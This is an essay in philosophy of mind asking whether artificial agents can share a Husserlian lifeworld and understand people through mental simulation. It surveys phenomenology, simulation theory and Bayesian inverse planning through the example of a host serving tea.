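# Can an artificial agent share a lifeworld and understand others by mental simulation?

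## What does it mean to share a lifeworld or to simulate a mind?

An artificial agent is a built system, such as a robot or a language-model agent, that selects actions based on its inputs. Whether such an agent could understand people depends in part on how people understand one another, which philosophers dispute. Phenomenologists, who study experience as people live through it, hold that we understand others against the background of a world we already share with them. Edmund Husserl (1859–1938) founded this school. Simulation theorists hold that we use our own minds as a model of other people's. Their view took its modern form in two articles that Robert Gordon and Jane Heal published in 1986. A machine that understood people would have to share a world with them on the first account, and use its own thinking to work through someone else's situation on the second.

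Suppose a guest has drunk two cups of tea and the host reaches for the pot. The guest turns his empty cup upside down on its saucer. Neither of them mentions tea, but the host puts the pot back and asks about the guest's journey home.

The lifeworld is Husserl's term for the world as people live in it together and take it for granted before any theory. In the lifeworld, a cup is something to drink from. A chemist's analysis of the glaze comes later and presupposes that somebody can already find the cup. (Martin Heidegger, who succeeded Husserl at Freiburg, wrote instead of being-in-the-world, the way a human being exists, already involved with things that matter to it.) In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Integration into the Human Lifeworld*, Durt (2022) notes that Husserl focused mostly on the universal structures of experience. Durt widens the term to include common sense, language, and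 the rules and laws that order everyday activities. We need this wider sense for the tea scene because turning a cup over is a custom that not everyone shares.

The background consists of the skills, customs and familiarity that let people make sense of a situation without having it explained. An upside-down cup in a hotel breakfast room means that nobody has used it yet, while on a draining board it means that the cup is wet. The host understands the cup without running through these possibilities. *Understanding Sophia?* (Fuchs, 2022) gives the example of a friend who asks for a hammer. The hearer has to know what a hammer is, understand what the friend wants, and have the bodily skill to pick it up and pass it over, though very little of this is stated in the request.

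The lived body (*Leib*, in Husserl's German) is the body as one senses and moves with it, as opposed to the body as a physical object (*Körper*). The guest does not have to locate his hand before moving it toward the cup, whereas a doctor who measures his grip strength treats the same hand as an object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl*, Husserl found both aspects together when one hand touches the other, because the touched hand has a surface like any other thing and also feels the touch. Husserl thought that we perceive other people's states of mind in their gestures and faces, so the host sees a refusal in the movement of the guest's hand. He added that such perception is always partial and open to correction. The host may be wrong, for example, if the guest wants more tea but is too polite to take it.

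Mental simulation, another description of what the host does, means using one's own capacities for thinking, feeling or planning to work out what someone else thinks, feels or will do. The host imagines that she has had two cups and has a train to catch, decides in that imagined situation that she wants no more, and attributes the same decision to the guest. *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a chess player who asks what she would do in her opponent's place. The main rival is theory theory, according to which the host applies a body of knowledge about how minds work. Interaction theorists reject both descriptions and think that she mostly perceives the gesture and responds to it.

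An intention is a commitment to act, while intentionality is the wider property of being about something. The guest intends to drink no more, and he intends the host to notice. The host's memory of the last visit and his private opinion that the tea was weak also have intentionality, though neither is a commitment to act. Husserl found intentionality in nearly all experience, including doubt and regret as well as seeing, but made an exception for sensations such as dizziness. Intentions are therefore only one kind of state that is about something. Even if a thermostat's reading is about the temperature of the room, it doesn't follow that the thermostat intends to keep the room warm.

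### Things and participants

The cup and the guest are both in the lifeworld, but only the guest is a participant, someone for whom the lifeworld is there. The cup is an object in it that people drink from, break, or turn over to make a point. In Husserl's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, persons and a common surrounding world belong together, and nobody could be a person for others without a world that is there for all of them. The host therefore meets the guest as somebody with his own view of the table and of her, and she may wonder how she looks to him with the pot in her hand.

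A thermostat is a less obvious case, since it registers something about the room and acts on it. Fuchs uses it to argue against the idea that enough feedback would amount to experience. A refrigerator's thermostat already has feedback, he argues, yet nobody supposes that the refrigerator feels too warm and decides to cool down. A defender of machine minds can reply that the simplest feedback device is a poor guide to the most complicated one, and the example does not refute this objection. It still helps with the definition by illustrating the difference between reacting to one's surroundings and having a world.

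Artificial agents do much more than thermostats, and Durt argues that calling them either objects or subjects misdescribes them. A self-driving car has to deal with stop signs and with pedestrians who want to cross, which belong to a world of rules and purposes as well as to the physical street. A nuclear power plant is complex too, but it doesn't have to deal with such things. Durt concludes that AI enters into the lifeworld more intimately than any earlier technology, though he denies that it experiences or understands anything there. The car does everything by means of data, which have to be interpreted to be about the world. A reader can understand the figure 8,849 as the approximate height of Mount Everest in meters, while a computer only processes it as a string of symbols. In Durt's view, a robot body would add sensors and motors but wouldn't change how the computer relates to the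 world.

His position puts the artificial agent somewhere between the cup and the guest. Its advantage is that it describes what such systems visibly do at a road crossing without crediting them with a point of view. But it assumes that no amount of symbol processing is by itself an understanding of what the symbols mean, which is contested. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, thinks that understanding can arise in a whole system from many simpler competences, none of which understands anything.

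### Simulators and targets

In mental simulation, the simulator tries to work out the mind of another, called the target. In the tea scene, the host is the simulator and the guest is the target. They may switch roles a moment later if the guest asks himself whether he would take offense in her position. A machine could in principle fill either role, but evidence about one role is not evidence about the other.

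Suppose a robot is serving the tea. It is a target of simulation if the guest imagines what he would do in its place and so expects it to come round again with the pot. People easily think this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* recounts the classic 1944 study in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people animations of moving geometric shapes. When asked what they had seen, the viewers almost invariably described agents with motives and purposes. Fuchs gives the example of a robotic lawnmower that seems to search in vain for its charging station, and onlookers feel sympathy for it. Such cases are evidence about the onlookers, but they leave open whether the lawnmower has any state of mind for the onlookers to get right.

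The robot is a simulator if it works out what the guest will do using the same processes it uses to plan its own actions. A correct prediction would not prove that it had done so, because it might have drawn on stored information about how guests behave, which would be closer to what theory theorists describe. The working definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires a simulated state to resemble the original and to come from a second use of the same kind of mechanism that produces the original. It also requires both to be mental states. If the robot has no mental states, a guest who puts himself in its place simulates nothing that is actually there, and a robot that runs its planning on the guest's situation does not mentally simulate him, however well it predicts when he will want tea. Applying the definition to machines therefore requires an independent view on whether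 they have mental states.

The word "simulation" can cause confusion here because it can also mean imitation. When Fuchs writes that a robot simulates feeling, he means that it produces the outward signs without the feeling, as when Sophia says "That makes me happy" in a tender voice. Mental simulation, by contrast, is a way of finding out about another person. A chatbot could imitate sympathy with stock phrases without modeling anyone, and another system could model people closely without displaying any sympathy.

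### The argument and its opponents

The case against machine understanding can be set out in four steps:

1. Understanding others rests on a lifeworld shared with them.
2. Machines cannot share that lifeworld.
3. So machines do not understand others.
4. And ascribing intentions to machines is a mistake.

Fuchs defends a version of this argument, but starts by asking whether people can understand robots as they understand someone, rather than as they understand an instruction manual. He argues that this would require the robot to mean something by its words and to take us as hearers who can grasp them. So if a robot cannot understand us, we cannot understand it in this sense either. The argument rests on what he calls conviviality, a common form of life that includes being born and growing, needing air and food, sleeping, and dying. Because they share this form of life, a host and a guest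 both know what thirst is. For Fuchs, a robot has no place in it because it has no living body, and speaking of a robot's beliefs and feelings is a category mistake, since it attributes to the robot states that a thing of its kind cannot have.

In 2022, Fuchs also listed simple questions that he said machines failed, such as where Peter's nose is when Peter is in New York. The list describes the systems of that time, and his argument does not depend on it. He allows that a later system might pass Alan Turing's test by being indistinguishable from a human in written conversation, but he holds that it would still not understand anyone.

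Theory theorists can deny the first step. If the host understands the guest by applying knowledge about minds, then anything that had this knowledge and could apply it could understand the guest too. Simulation theorists can also deny it, by arguing that the host needs only her own mind and an idea of the guest's situation. But some simulation theorists may think that the host's mind is a good model of the guest's only because the two grew up with similar bodies and manners. They would then accept the first step and regard simulation as something people do within a lifeworld they already share.

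The second step has other opponents. Robot functionalism, a label that Fuchs takes from Noel Sharkey and Tom Ziemke, is the view that a robot with a body and patterns of interaction sufficiently like ours could develop its own intentionality. Its adherents can accept everything that phenomenologists say about the host and the guest and still expect a suitable robot to share their lifeworld. Someone who thinks the lifeworld consists chiefly of language and custom might not even require a body.

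It also matters whether "cannot" applies only to present machines or to every possible machine. Enactivists think that mind arises in a living being's activity of maintaining itself and making sense of its surroundings, so they have reason to exclude any machine that has nothing of its own to maintain. It is less clear whether they must exclude every possible machine. In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with something like homeostasis, the regulation by which an organism keeps its inner state within livable bounds, so that the robots would have a concern for themselves. Fuchs points out that Man and Damasio themselves had doubts about whether the result would be more than an imitation. A reader who finds the proposal promising can agree that present machines are outside the lifeworld but deny that machines must always be.

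The third step follows from the first two only if the first covers every way of understanding others. If the first describes only how people do it, a machine might do it differently. Turing and Dennett, on Fuchs's reading, go further and measure understanding by performance. By that measure, a robot that responded as a good host does to the overturned cup and everything else at the table would lack nothing that matters. Durt objects by distinguishing intelligent actions from intelligent solutions. A pupil who copies the right answers from the teacher's manual hands in intelligent solutions without understanding any of the tasks.

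The fourth step needs another premise. A fox may intend to get into the henhouse without any idea of what the farmer thinks, so a failure to understand others does not by itself rule out intentions. Fuchs supplies the premise that intentionality requires phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be in the intentional state. Dennett denies this. Taking what he calls the "intentional stance" means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and the system need not be conscious for us to do so. Someone who agreed with Dennett only on this point could accept the first three steps and still say that the tea robot intends to refill the cup. Fuchs accepts that people take the intentional stance toward machines, usually knowing that the machines are not conscious. He worries that people will forget this as machines become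 more lifelike, so he recommends phrases such as "simulated intentionality" as a reminder.

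## How do Husserl and Heidegger explain our understanding of others?

Husserl and Heidegger both connect our understanding of others with a shared world. Husserl starts from one person's experience and asks how another person, and a world common to both, can appear in it. But Heidegger denies that anyone starts from their own experience alone. In his view, the host can make sense of the guest's overturned cup only because she already lives among others. What a machine would need to understand people depends partly on which of them is right.

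### From one's own body to another person

In *Cartesian Meditations* (1931), Husserl addresses an objection to his method. Phenomenologists describe the world as it appears in experience, which seems to leave each of them alone with his own experiences (solipsism). The fifth meditation therefore asks how I come to experience somebody as a person other than me.

Husserl begins by setting aside everything in experience that refers to other people. Books and tools lose their usual meaning, because part of that meaning is that they are there for everyone in a certain community. A table no longer counts as something others could see. This goes further than imagining oneself alone. Husserl remarks that if a plague left only one survivor, that person's world would still be one that anybody could experience. He calls what remains the sphere of ownness. It contains bare things in space, and my own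 body stands out among them as the only one in which I feel touch or warmth and the only one I move directly.

When another person comes into view, there is only a body resembling mine within the sphere of ownness. According to Husserl, the two bodies form a pair. Pairing is a kind of association in which two things that appear together and resemble each other automatically take on each other's meaning. I already experience my own body as living, so the other body appears to me as living too. This can happen while I pay no attention to myself, because my body is always present when I perceive anything.

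When I perceive the other person's body, I also become aware of experiences that I do not have. Husserl calls this appresentation, the awareness of something as present together with what one strictly perceives. When I look at the front of a house, for example, I also take it to have a back. I can walk around to see the back, but I can never have the other person's experiences. Husserl doesn't think better access would remove this limit, because if the host felt the guest's thirst as she feels her own, it would be her thirst, and ultimately the two would be one person.

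The host's body is always "here" for her, and the guest's is "there". If she walked around the table and sat in his chair, she would see the same teapot from the other side. His body therefore reminds her of how her own would look "if I were there", and she takes him to have the views that she would have from his chair. But she still has the views from her own chair, and nobody can be in both places at once, so the views from his chair must belong to somebody else. This is why Husserl denies that we experience other people as duplicates of ourselves.

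The host can confirm all this only indirectly, as the guest's behavior continues to fit together. He reaches for things, his eyes follow the pot, and he frowns when something has annoyed him. If his behavior stops fitting together, she experiences his body as a pseudo-organism. Husserl compares this to memory. I cannot experience yesterday's breakfast again, but other memories that agree with my memory of it confirm that it took place.

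This standard mentions only behavior, so a robot that never did anything discordant would continue to appear to the host as a living body. Husserl even holds that someone whom I consistently verify as another person is, for me, an actually existing other. But he is describing what it means to experience somebody as another, and the next gesture can always disrupt an experience that has been consistent so far. His account explains how the host could come to take the robot for a person, but it doesn't give her a test for whether the robot has a point of view.

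### Why pairing is not an inference

Husserl denies that we understand other people by analogy, reasoning that "I am in pain when I wince, so that wincing body is probably in pain too." He gives the example of a child who understands for the first time what scissors are for. From then on, the child sees scissors as scissors at first glance, without recalling the first pair, comparing it with the new one and drawing a conclusion. In much the same way, the host sees the guest's hand as pushing the cup away.

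The comparison is limited because the child can test the new scissors by cutting with them, but the host can't try out the guest's mind. It illustrates how we can carry a meaning over from one case to another without reasoning, but it doesn't show that we are right to do so. A psychologist could also reply that the host makes an inference without being aware of it, and a description of experience can't rule this out. Such a description does count against the idea that we consciously reason from our own case to other minds.

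Husserl also rejected the theory of the German philosopher Theodor Lipps, which replaced the argument from analogy with imitation. *Empathy, Embodiment and Interpersonal Understanding* (Zahavi, 2010) describes Lipps's view that seeing someone's expression gives me a tendency to reproduce it. This evokes the feeling that normally goes with the expression, and I project that feeling onto the other person. Husserl replied that I don't have to become furious to recognize the fury in an attacker's face. Edith Stein, who worked as Husserl's assistant, objected that Lipps had at most explained why a feeling arises in me, not how I understand that somebody else has it. Zahavi illustrates Stein's own view with a friend who tells me that he has lost his mother. I see his distress in his face, but I don't feel it as he does.

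Stein and Husserl disagreed with Max Scheler, who claimed that we can in principle experience other people's states as directly as our own. For Stein and Husserl, we do experience a friend's distress, but only the friend has it in the first person. Zahavi thinks we can partly reconcile the two positions by allowing more than one way to experience a mind. On that view, a host's access to his guest's mind is not a poor substitute for his access to his own.

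Husserl still gives one's own case a large role. He says that I easily understand an angry or cheerful person's conduct "from my own conduct under similar circumstances". A simulation theorist could accept this almost unchanged, although Zahavi argues that experience of oneself is a precondition for understanding others, not a model of them. Husserl adds that the transfer also runs the other way. When the host understands the guest, she may notice, for instance, that she too turns down tea when she would like more.

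### The lifeworld as horizon and ground

Once the host experiences the guest as having a view of his own, she also experiences the teapot as something they both see. It looks different from each chair, but it is one pot in one space. According to Husserl, the first thing they have in common is the guest's own body, which she sees over there while he moves it from within. So nature is the first shared world, and the world of culture builds on it. Husserl therefore explains the shared world by our experience of others, and not the reverse.

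In *The Crisis of European Sciences and Transcendental Phenomenology*, which he left unfinished in the 1930s, Husserl (1970, English translation) starts instead from the world people already share. We have it, he writes, "in living together", as we consider the same objects, value them and plan what to do with them. This lifeworld is a horizon, meaning that we encounter everything within it. Even unfamiliar things belong to types we know. Somebody who opens a cupboard in a strange kitchen doesn't know what is inside but has a fair idea of the sort of thing to expect. Correcting a mistake also presupposes the world. If the host discovers that the sugar bowl contains salt, she gives up one belief but still takes the bowl, the table and the guest for granted.

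The lifeworld is also the ground of science, which is itself one of the activities people pursue there. A physicist has to see the measuring instruments, hear the time signal and estimate lengths by eye, and treats the marks on a scale as real things. Husserl's example is Einstein's use of Albert Michelson's experiments on light. Einstein relied on the apparatus, on other researchers who had copied it, and on Michelson as a human being whose work was open to anyone. He did not need a scientific theory of Michelson's psychology. People perceive the apparatus but not the ideal objects of a finished theory, such as a geometrical straight line. They form the idea of such a line with the help of things like straight table edges.

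A scientific realist, who thinks physics describes the world as it is apart from us, can accept this as an account of how we get evidence. Physicists must read dials to learn about particles, but that doesn't make dials more fundamental than particles. A more modest version of Husserl's point still holds, which is that scientists can use a measurement only because they already know what an instrument is and can rely on a colleague's report. Durt applies the same thought to computers, remarking that data need interpretation to be about the world.

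The *Crisis* need not contradict the fifth meditation. In the meditation, Husserl analyzes an experience that is already complete to find out what it involves. He says he is not describing a time when a person knew only himself and had yet to discover others. He also says that I can experience a world only in communion with others like me. But he still gives the single self priority in his explanation, which Heidegger thinks is a mistake.

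### Heidegger's criticism of empathy

Heidegger published his criticism in *Being and Time* in 1927, before the book he seems to be criticizing appeared, and he was arguing against theories of empathy in general. His argument starts in sections 14 to 18 with things in use, which he calls ready-to-hand. He describes our everyday surroundings as a web of equipment in which each item makes sense only in relation to other items and to the ends for which people act. A needle, for example, is for sewing, and sewing is for making a coat that will keep somebody warm. The needle is merely present-at-hand if someone regards it as a piece of steel with a certain length and weight.

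The purposes in this web end with the person for whose sake the rest is done. Heidegger calls this person Dasein, his word for the kind of being that each of us is. Dasein's own being "is an issue" for it, so the wearer of the coat, unlike the coat, has a life that matters to her.

In *Being-in-the-World as Being-with and Being-One's-Self. The "They"*, the chapter of *Being and Time* that contains section 26, Heidegger argues that we meet other people within this web. The tailor cuts the coat to fit a wearer and buys the cloth from a supplier who serves him well or badly. A walker keeps to the edge of a field and sees that its owner looks after it. Even an unfamiliar boat indicates that somebody sails in it. In these cases, we do not first perceive a mere object and then add the person in thought.

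Heidegger claims that existing alongside others is part of human existence from the start, whether or not anyone is nearby. He calls this being-with. Even someone on an empty island is with others in this sense, because only a being that exists this way can miss other people. A person can also be alone in a group, and adding more people might not change that. By "the others" Heidegger means the people among whom I count myself and from whom I mostly do not distinguish myself, rather than everyone except me.

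We deal with people differently from equipment, and Heidegger calls this way of dealing with them solicitude (*Fürsorge*). It includes indifference, since two strangers who pass without a glance are still ignoring each other, which two chairs cannot do. Among the more active forms, he contrasts taking over another person's task with helping that person take it up. For example, a host who insists on arranging a guest's whole journey may leave the guest dependent on her without either of them noticing.

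Heidegger then criticizes the usual theory of empathy, which starts with an isolated subject and another who is closed to view, and introduces empathy as a bridge between them. If empathy consists of projecting my relation to myself onto someone else, the other person becomes a duplicate of me. The theory also assumes that relating to oneself is the same as relating to another, so it does not explain how I could encounter the other as other. Heidegger concludes that "only on the basis of Being-with does 'empathy' become possible". Understanding people takes special effort when they are aloof or hide what they feel, and these cases mislead philosophers into thinking that all understanding of others begins with such effort.

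This argument works better against Lipps than against Husserl. Lipps wrote that other people are, psychologically considered, duplications of myself. Husserl expressly rejects the idea that others are duplicates, and his solitary sphere is a product of abstraction. Husserl and Heidegger also agree that the last survivor of a plague would still have a world meant for others. They disagree about whether the meaning of "another person" has to be explained from one's own case. Heidegger thinks it doesn't, because one's own case has always included others.

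Heidegger's notion of being-with may explain why the host expects to find somebody across the table, but not how she knows that this guest has had enough tea. He acknowledges that empathy still presents problems and leaves them to a separate inquiry. A critic may also ask why living with others from the start should make an explanation unnecessary, since children hear language from birth and linguists still try to explain how they learn it.

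### Reciprocity in Schutz and Merleau-Ponty

Alfred Schutz, who applied phenomenology to sociology, asked how much of another person we experience directly. In his example, which Zahavi discusses, we watch a man chopping wood. We may perceive his effort but not his reason for chopping. To find out whether he is, say, earning a wage or heating his house, we have to interpret what he does in a wider context. Schutz also distinguishes expressive movements, such as reddening with anger, from expressive acts, which are meant to tell another person something. The guest who overturns his cup performs an expressive act, and the host understands it only if she recognizes that he intended it for her.

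Two people who are face to face, each aware of the other's attention, are in what Schutz calls a we-relationship. Someone secretly watching the tea party through the window isn't in one, however much he learns. Schutz holds that the participants understand each other in the exchange itself and turn to imagination, memory or general knowledge mainly afterward. But they still bring a stock of knowledge to the meeting, including what they know of each other's habits.

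In later essays, Schutz wrote that people in such dealings take for granted a reciprocity of perspectives. They assume that if they changed places, each would see things much as the other does now, which turns Husserl's "if I were there" into an everyday expectation. They also assume that their different interests and life histories do not matter for the purpose at hand. The host cares about the tea because she chose it, and the guest because he is cold, but both can treat the pot simply as the pot. These assumptions sometimes fail, as when only one of the two knows what an overturned cup means. Schutz thereby adds mutual trust to the shared world, since each person counts on the other to make the same assumptions.

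Maurice Merleau-Ponty thought that reciprocity begins in the body, before anyone assumes anything. In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), he describes a fifteen-month-old baby who opens its mouth when he playfully takes one of its fingers between his teeth and pretends to bite. The baby has hardly seen its own face in a mirror, and its teeth don't look like his, so he doubts that it compares the two mouths. He thinks the baby understands biting from the outset as something either of them can do. A single game is weak evidence about how understanding begins, and the baby might have learned it by playing before. But the example addresses a difficulty in Husserl's account. Pairing requires my body to resemble another's, although I mostly feel my own and see the other. If both bodies can perform the same actions, they can resemble each other without looking alike.

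### Four conditions of participation

These accounts suggest four conditions for being a participant in the lifeworld. The list is this report's reconstruction, and none of the authors gives it:

- A lived body: the participant senses and acts through a body that it experiences as its own.
- Practical skill: the participant can deal with things in use without having their purposes spelled out.
- Something at stake: it matters to the participant itself how things go.
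- A place among others: the participant treats others as participants, and they can treat it as one.

Husserl and Merleau-Ponty give the strongest support for treating the lived body as a separate condition for understanding others. Husserl's account depends on it because we understand another person partly by pairing their body with our own. Heidegger hardly mentions the body in his chapter on being-with, and he explains even the word "here" by reference to whatever a person is busy with "over there". Someone relying only on Heidegger might not list the body as a separate condition, though it is hard to see how anyone could use a tool such as a needle without one.

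The emphasis on practical skill comes chiefly from Heidegger, and Hubert Dreyfus later made such skill the center of his criticism of AI. Husserl gives this emphasis some support. He describes the body as a set of things I can do, such as pushing or touching, and says that human life always relates to a practical world. But in his fifth meditation, perceiving a thing comes before using it, an order Heidegger reverses.

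Heidegger is also the clearest that something must be at stake. Husserl says only that things in the common world can matter, or fail to matter, to each person in his living and striving. Schutz's account requires this too, because the wage or the fire gives the woodcutter a reason to work only if he cares about it. These accounts leave open what must be at stake. Heidegger does not define it as survival, and a person may care more about a promise than about staying alive.

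Husserl, Heidegger, Schutz and Merleau-Ponty all require a place among others. Husserl explains this place by starting from the experience of a single self, while Heidegger treats it as basic. Schutz makes it mutual, which is why the definition above has two sides. The baby Merleau-Ponty describes seems to have such a place before it has much practical skill, so the conditions may not develop together.

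Husserl and Heidegger present these conditions as features of human life, and requiring them of every possible participant would take a further argument. Nor do they argue that anything that met all four would be a participant. Heidegger would probably object to a checklist, since he regards being-with and being-in-the-world as equally basic aspects of one way of existing. If he is right, an engineer could not supply them one at a time.

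### Does participation come in degrees?

Husserl allows that people can share a world incompletely. A blind or deaf person lacks whole layers of what others perceive, but lives in the same world because other layers agree. Husserl treats animals similarly, as variants of a human norm, and distinguishes higher animals from lower ones. He adds that I myself am the original norm for all other people. This account of animals describes how a dog appears to its owner, and may be a poor guide to what the world is like for the dog. In Scheler's example, we see from a dog's wagging tail that it is pleased to see us, which suggests that we can at least understand some expressions we could not produce.

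Infants are a harder case for Husserl. He says that every child has to build up its idea of the world, and the child with the scissors is partway through doing so. Husserl leaves open how this development begins, and he postpones the problems of birth and death to later work. His account therefore implies that children come to share more of the world over time, but it doesn't settle whether a newborn already participates in it.

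Husserl's most detailed case is culture. Everyone has access to the same nature, but access to a culture depends on one's history. A foreigner first understands the people he meets only as human beings who have some culture or other. He then has to work step by step toward understanding their present and their past, using a kind of empathy directed at the whole community. Husserl thinks that members of the community can understand its past with a directness that outsiders never attain. In later manuscripts he speaks of a home world and alien worlds. But he denies that two communities could live in entirely separate worlds. Even beings on stars we cannot see would have surroundings that belong to the one objective world, and only accident would prevent us from discovering them.

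Heidegger's being-with does not vary in this way. People can be close, indifferent or lonely, but these are all ways of being with others, and anyone who exists as Dasein already has being-with. Heidegger could accept that the foreigner knows fewer customs than the host while denying that the foreigner participates any less.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Husserl's examples all concern beings whom he already regards as subjects. These beings differ in how much of a world they share, but it doesn't follow that being a subject comes in degrees. A foreigner who has never seen anyone turn a cup over lacks one custom, but he has a body, knows how to drink from a cup, and would rather not offend his host. An artificial agent that had learned the custom from books but met none of the four conditions would be in nearly the opposite position. We can't place such an agent on Husserl's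 scale from home to alien worlds.

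## What does mental simulation require, and does it presuppose a shared world?

Husserl thought that we understand an angry person's conduct from our own conduct in similar circumstances, but he didn't present this as a procedure for predicting what the other person will do. Simulation theorists do, and they try to describe its steps. They disagree about the steps, so a machine might be able to simulate a person according to one theorist but not another.

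### Three versions of simulation

Alvin Goldman developed the standard version in a 1989 article and in his book *Simulating Minds* (2006). Normally, a person's beliefs and desires go into her decision process, and she acts on the decision that comes out. When she simulates somebody, she feeds pretend beliefs and desires into the same process, disconnects it from action, and attributes the resulting decision to the other person. The host who decides against a third cup while simulating her guest has not made that decision for herself, so she can still pour herself more.

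According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman adds a stage between deciding and ascribing. Before the host can ascribe a decision to anyone, she has to recognize that her simulation has produced a decision rather than a hope or a suspicion. Goldman calls this introspection and compares it to perception, because he thinks a brain mechanism registers a state's neural properties and sorts the state by type. In *Mind in practice*, de Bruin (2010) points out that to recognize a decision, the host must already have some idea of what a decision is. Goldman thought people get such ideas at least partly from introspection, but he admitted he couldn't explain how.

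The host also has to keep her own states out of the simulation, which Goldman calls quarantining them. If she loves this tea, she may include her own liking for it among the pretended desires and so expect the guest to want a third cup. Quarantining takes effort, so Goldman predicts that people will often credit others with what they themselves would think or want. Psychologists find many egocentric errors of this kind, including the curse of knowledge, in which people assume that others know what they know.

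Theory theorists explain the host's success by crediting her with tacit knowledge of principles. One such principle is that, other things being equal, people who want something will decide on an action they believe will get it for them. Some theory theorists think children discover these principles by testing and revising hypotheses, as scientists do, while others think many of them are innate. Goldman objected that philosophers had not managed to state the principles well, which is strange if everyone constantly relies on them. He also thought the host could do without them. An engineer can predict how an airplane will behave from aerodynamic theory or by testing a model in a wind tunnel. Similarly, the host can use her own decision process as a model of someone else's.

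Goldman's 1989 article, as quoted by de Bruin, sets two conditions for a simulation to be accurate. The simulator must start from the same mental states as the target, and the process that then operates on those states must be the same as the target's or similar in the relevant respects. A host who knows everything about her guest's afternoon will still misjudge him if he makes decisions in a quite different way.

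Jane Heal's version, which she calls co-cognition, involves fewer mental mechanisms. It means thinking about the same subject matter as the other person. To work out what the guest will conclude about his train, the host thinks about the timetable and the walk to the station. These are thoughts about trains and streets, and she would have the same ones if she were going to the station herself.

In *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation*, Heal (2009) presents this as an a priori claim about how certain abilities of a person are related, not an empirical hypothesis about processes below the level of the person. She kept the term "off-line simulation" for the empirical hypothesis. According to *Rethinking Co-cognition*, a reply that favors theory theory, she did so because she thought that using one word for both had led to debates at cross purposes. If the brain had one mechanism for real decisions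 and a second, working on exactly the same principles, for imagined ones, the host would not be reusing her decision mechanism, as many simulation theorists require, but she would still be thinking through the guest's situation. Heal concludes that the definition of simulation should not mention mechanisms.

Heal limits co-cognition to rational connections between states that have content. If the guest wants sushi and believes he can order it by phone from a certain restaurant, the host can work out that he will call that restaurant. But if he has taken a drug, she can't work out its effects by thinking about what he thinks, and has to know what the drug does. So the target's thoughts must be rationally connected in a way the simulator can follow, and the simulator must be able to think competently about the subject, but neither needs a particular kind of brain.

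Robert Gordon rejects both introspection and any inference from oneself to the other person. His host imagines being the guest, as an actor becomes a character, rather than imagining what she would do in the guest's chair, as Goldman's host does. Within the imagined scene, "I" refers to the guest, so she can find out what he believes without examining her own states. Gordon draws on Gareth Evans's observation that people answer the question "Do I believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield?" by thinking about the two cities. In the same way, the host asks, as the guest, whether the last train leaves at six, and if it does in his world, he believes that it does.

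Perner (1994) takes up Heal's objection to this proposal. The pretense has to end, and the host then has to say something about the guest in the real world, which seems to require some sort of introspective access. Peter Carruthers also objects that asking whether the train leaves at six may reveal a belief, but not whether the guest fears this, intends to do something about it, or merely wonders. Gordon can answer that people often understand each other without judging that anyone is in a particular mental state. The host may put down the pot simply because, seen from the guest's chair, there is a train to catch. This answer is plausible while she is dealing with the guest, but less so when she later explains to her husband what the guest wanted.

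Gordon's account thus requires less of the simulator than Goldman's does, since the simulator needs no concepts of mental states. But it still requires the target to respond to the world much as the simulator does.

### Inverse planning

In these examples, the host works forward from the guest's situation to his decision. At the table, however, she sees the gesture first and has to work back to the reason for it. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum call this inverse planning. As Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, explains, they modeled it on a theory of vision according to which the brain interprets a scene by running the process of producing such a scene in reverse. Someone who interprets an action likewise looks for the intention most likely to have produced it. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

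P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability, before the guest does anything, that he has a certain goal. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that he would perform this action if he had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the posterior probabilities, the host multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of the products.

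Suppose a guest turns a cup over and the host considers three possible reasons. The guest may be declining more tea, tidying the table, or letting the cup dry.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of turning the cup over | Product | Host's posterior | Posterior for an observer who never considers declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining tea | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.81 | none |
| Tidying | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
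| Drying the cup | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

The products add up to 0.37, and 0.30 is about 81 percent of that, so the host is fairly confident that the guest wants no more tea.

Suppose another observer comes from a place where nobody turns cups over to decline tea, and this explanation doesn't occur to him. He considers only the other two goals and rescales their priors to add up to one, which gives 0.75 for tidying and 0.25 for drying. After multiplying by the same likelihoods, he concludes that the guest is probably drying the cup, with a probability of about 0.57. His arithmetic is correct, but he has in effect given declining a prior of zero, so its probability would stay at zero even if the guest turned over more cups.

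Perhaps this observer is too ignorant to be realistic, since almost everybody knows that guests sometimes have had enough. A more realistic stranger considers that the guest may want no more but thinks that such a guest would say so. If he puts the probability that a guest who wants no more would turn the cup over at 0.02 instead of 0.5, his posterior for declining is about 0.15. Like the first observer, he favors drying, at about 0.49. Then the host lifts the pot and the guest shakes his head. If the stranger thinks the probability of this response is 0.4 for a guest who wants no more and 0.02 for a guest with either of the other goals, his posterior for declining rises to about 0.77. The first observer sees the same headshake and stays at 0.57 for drying.

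Missing background can therefore leave an observer with a poor estimate of how people behave, or without a hypothesis he needs. More evidence can improve the estimate, but he can't recover the missing hypothesis by calculating with the ones he has. On his figures, the probability that anyone would turn the cup over was only 0.175, compared with the host's 0.37. This might lead him to suspect that his list of hypotheses is incomplete, but he still wouldn't know what to add. He could ask the host or watch what other guests do, and either way he would be learning the custom from people who already have it.

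The host could use this formula with or without simulating. To get the likelihood of 0.5, she might consult a theory of how people plan, or she might give her own planning process the pretend goal of declining tea and see how often it comes up with turning the cup over. Gordon thinks only the second should be called inverse planning, and calls the first "inverse plan-theorizing". He observes that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum started from theory theory and described their model accordingly, but acknowledged in 2009 that a simulation account would fit their data just as well. So such a model's success in predicting people's judgments is not evidence for either view.

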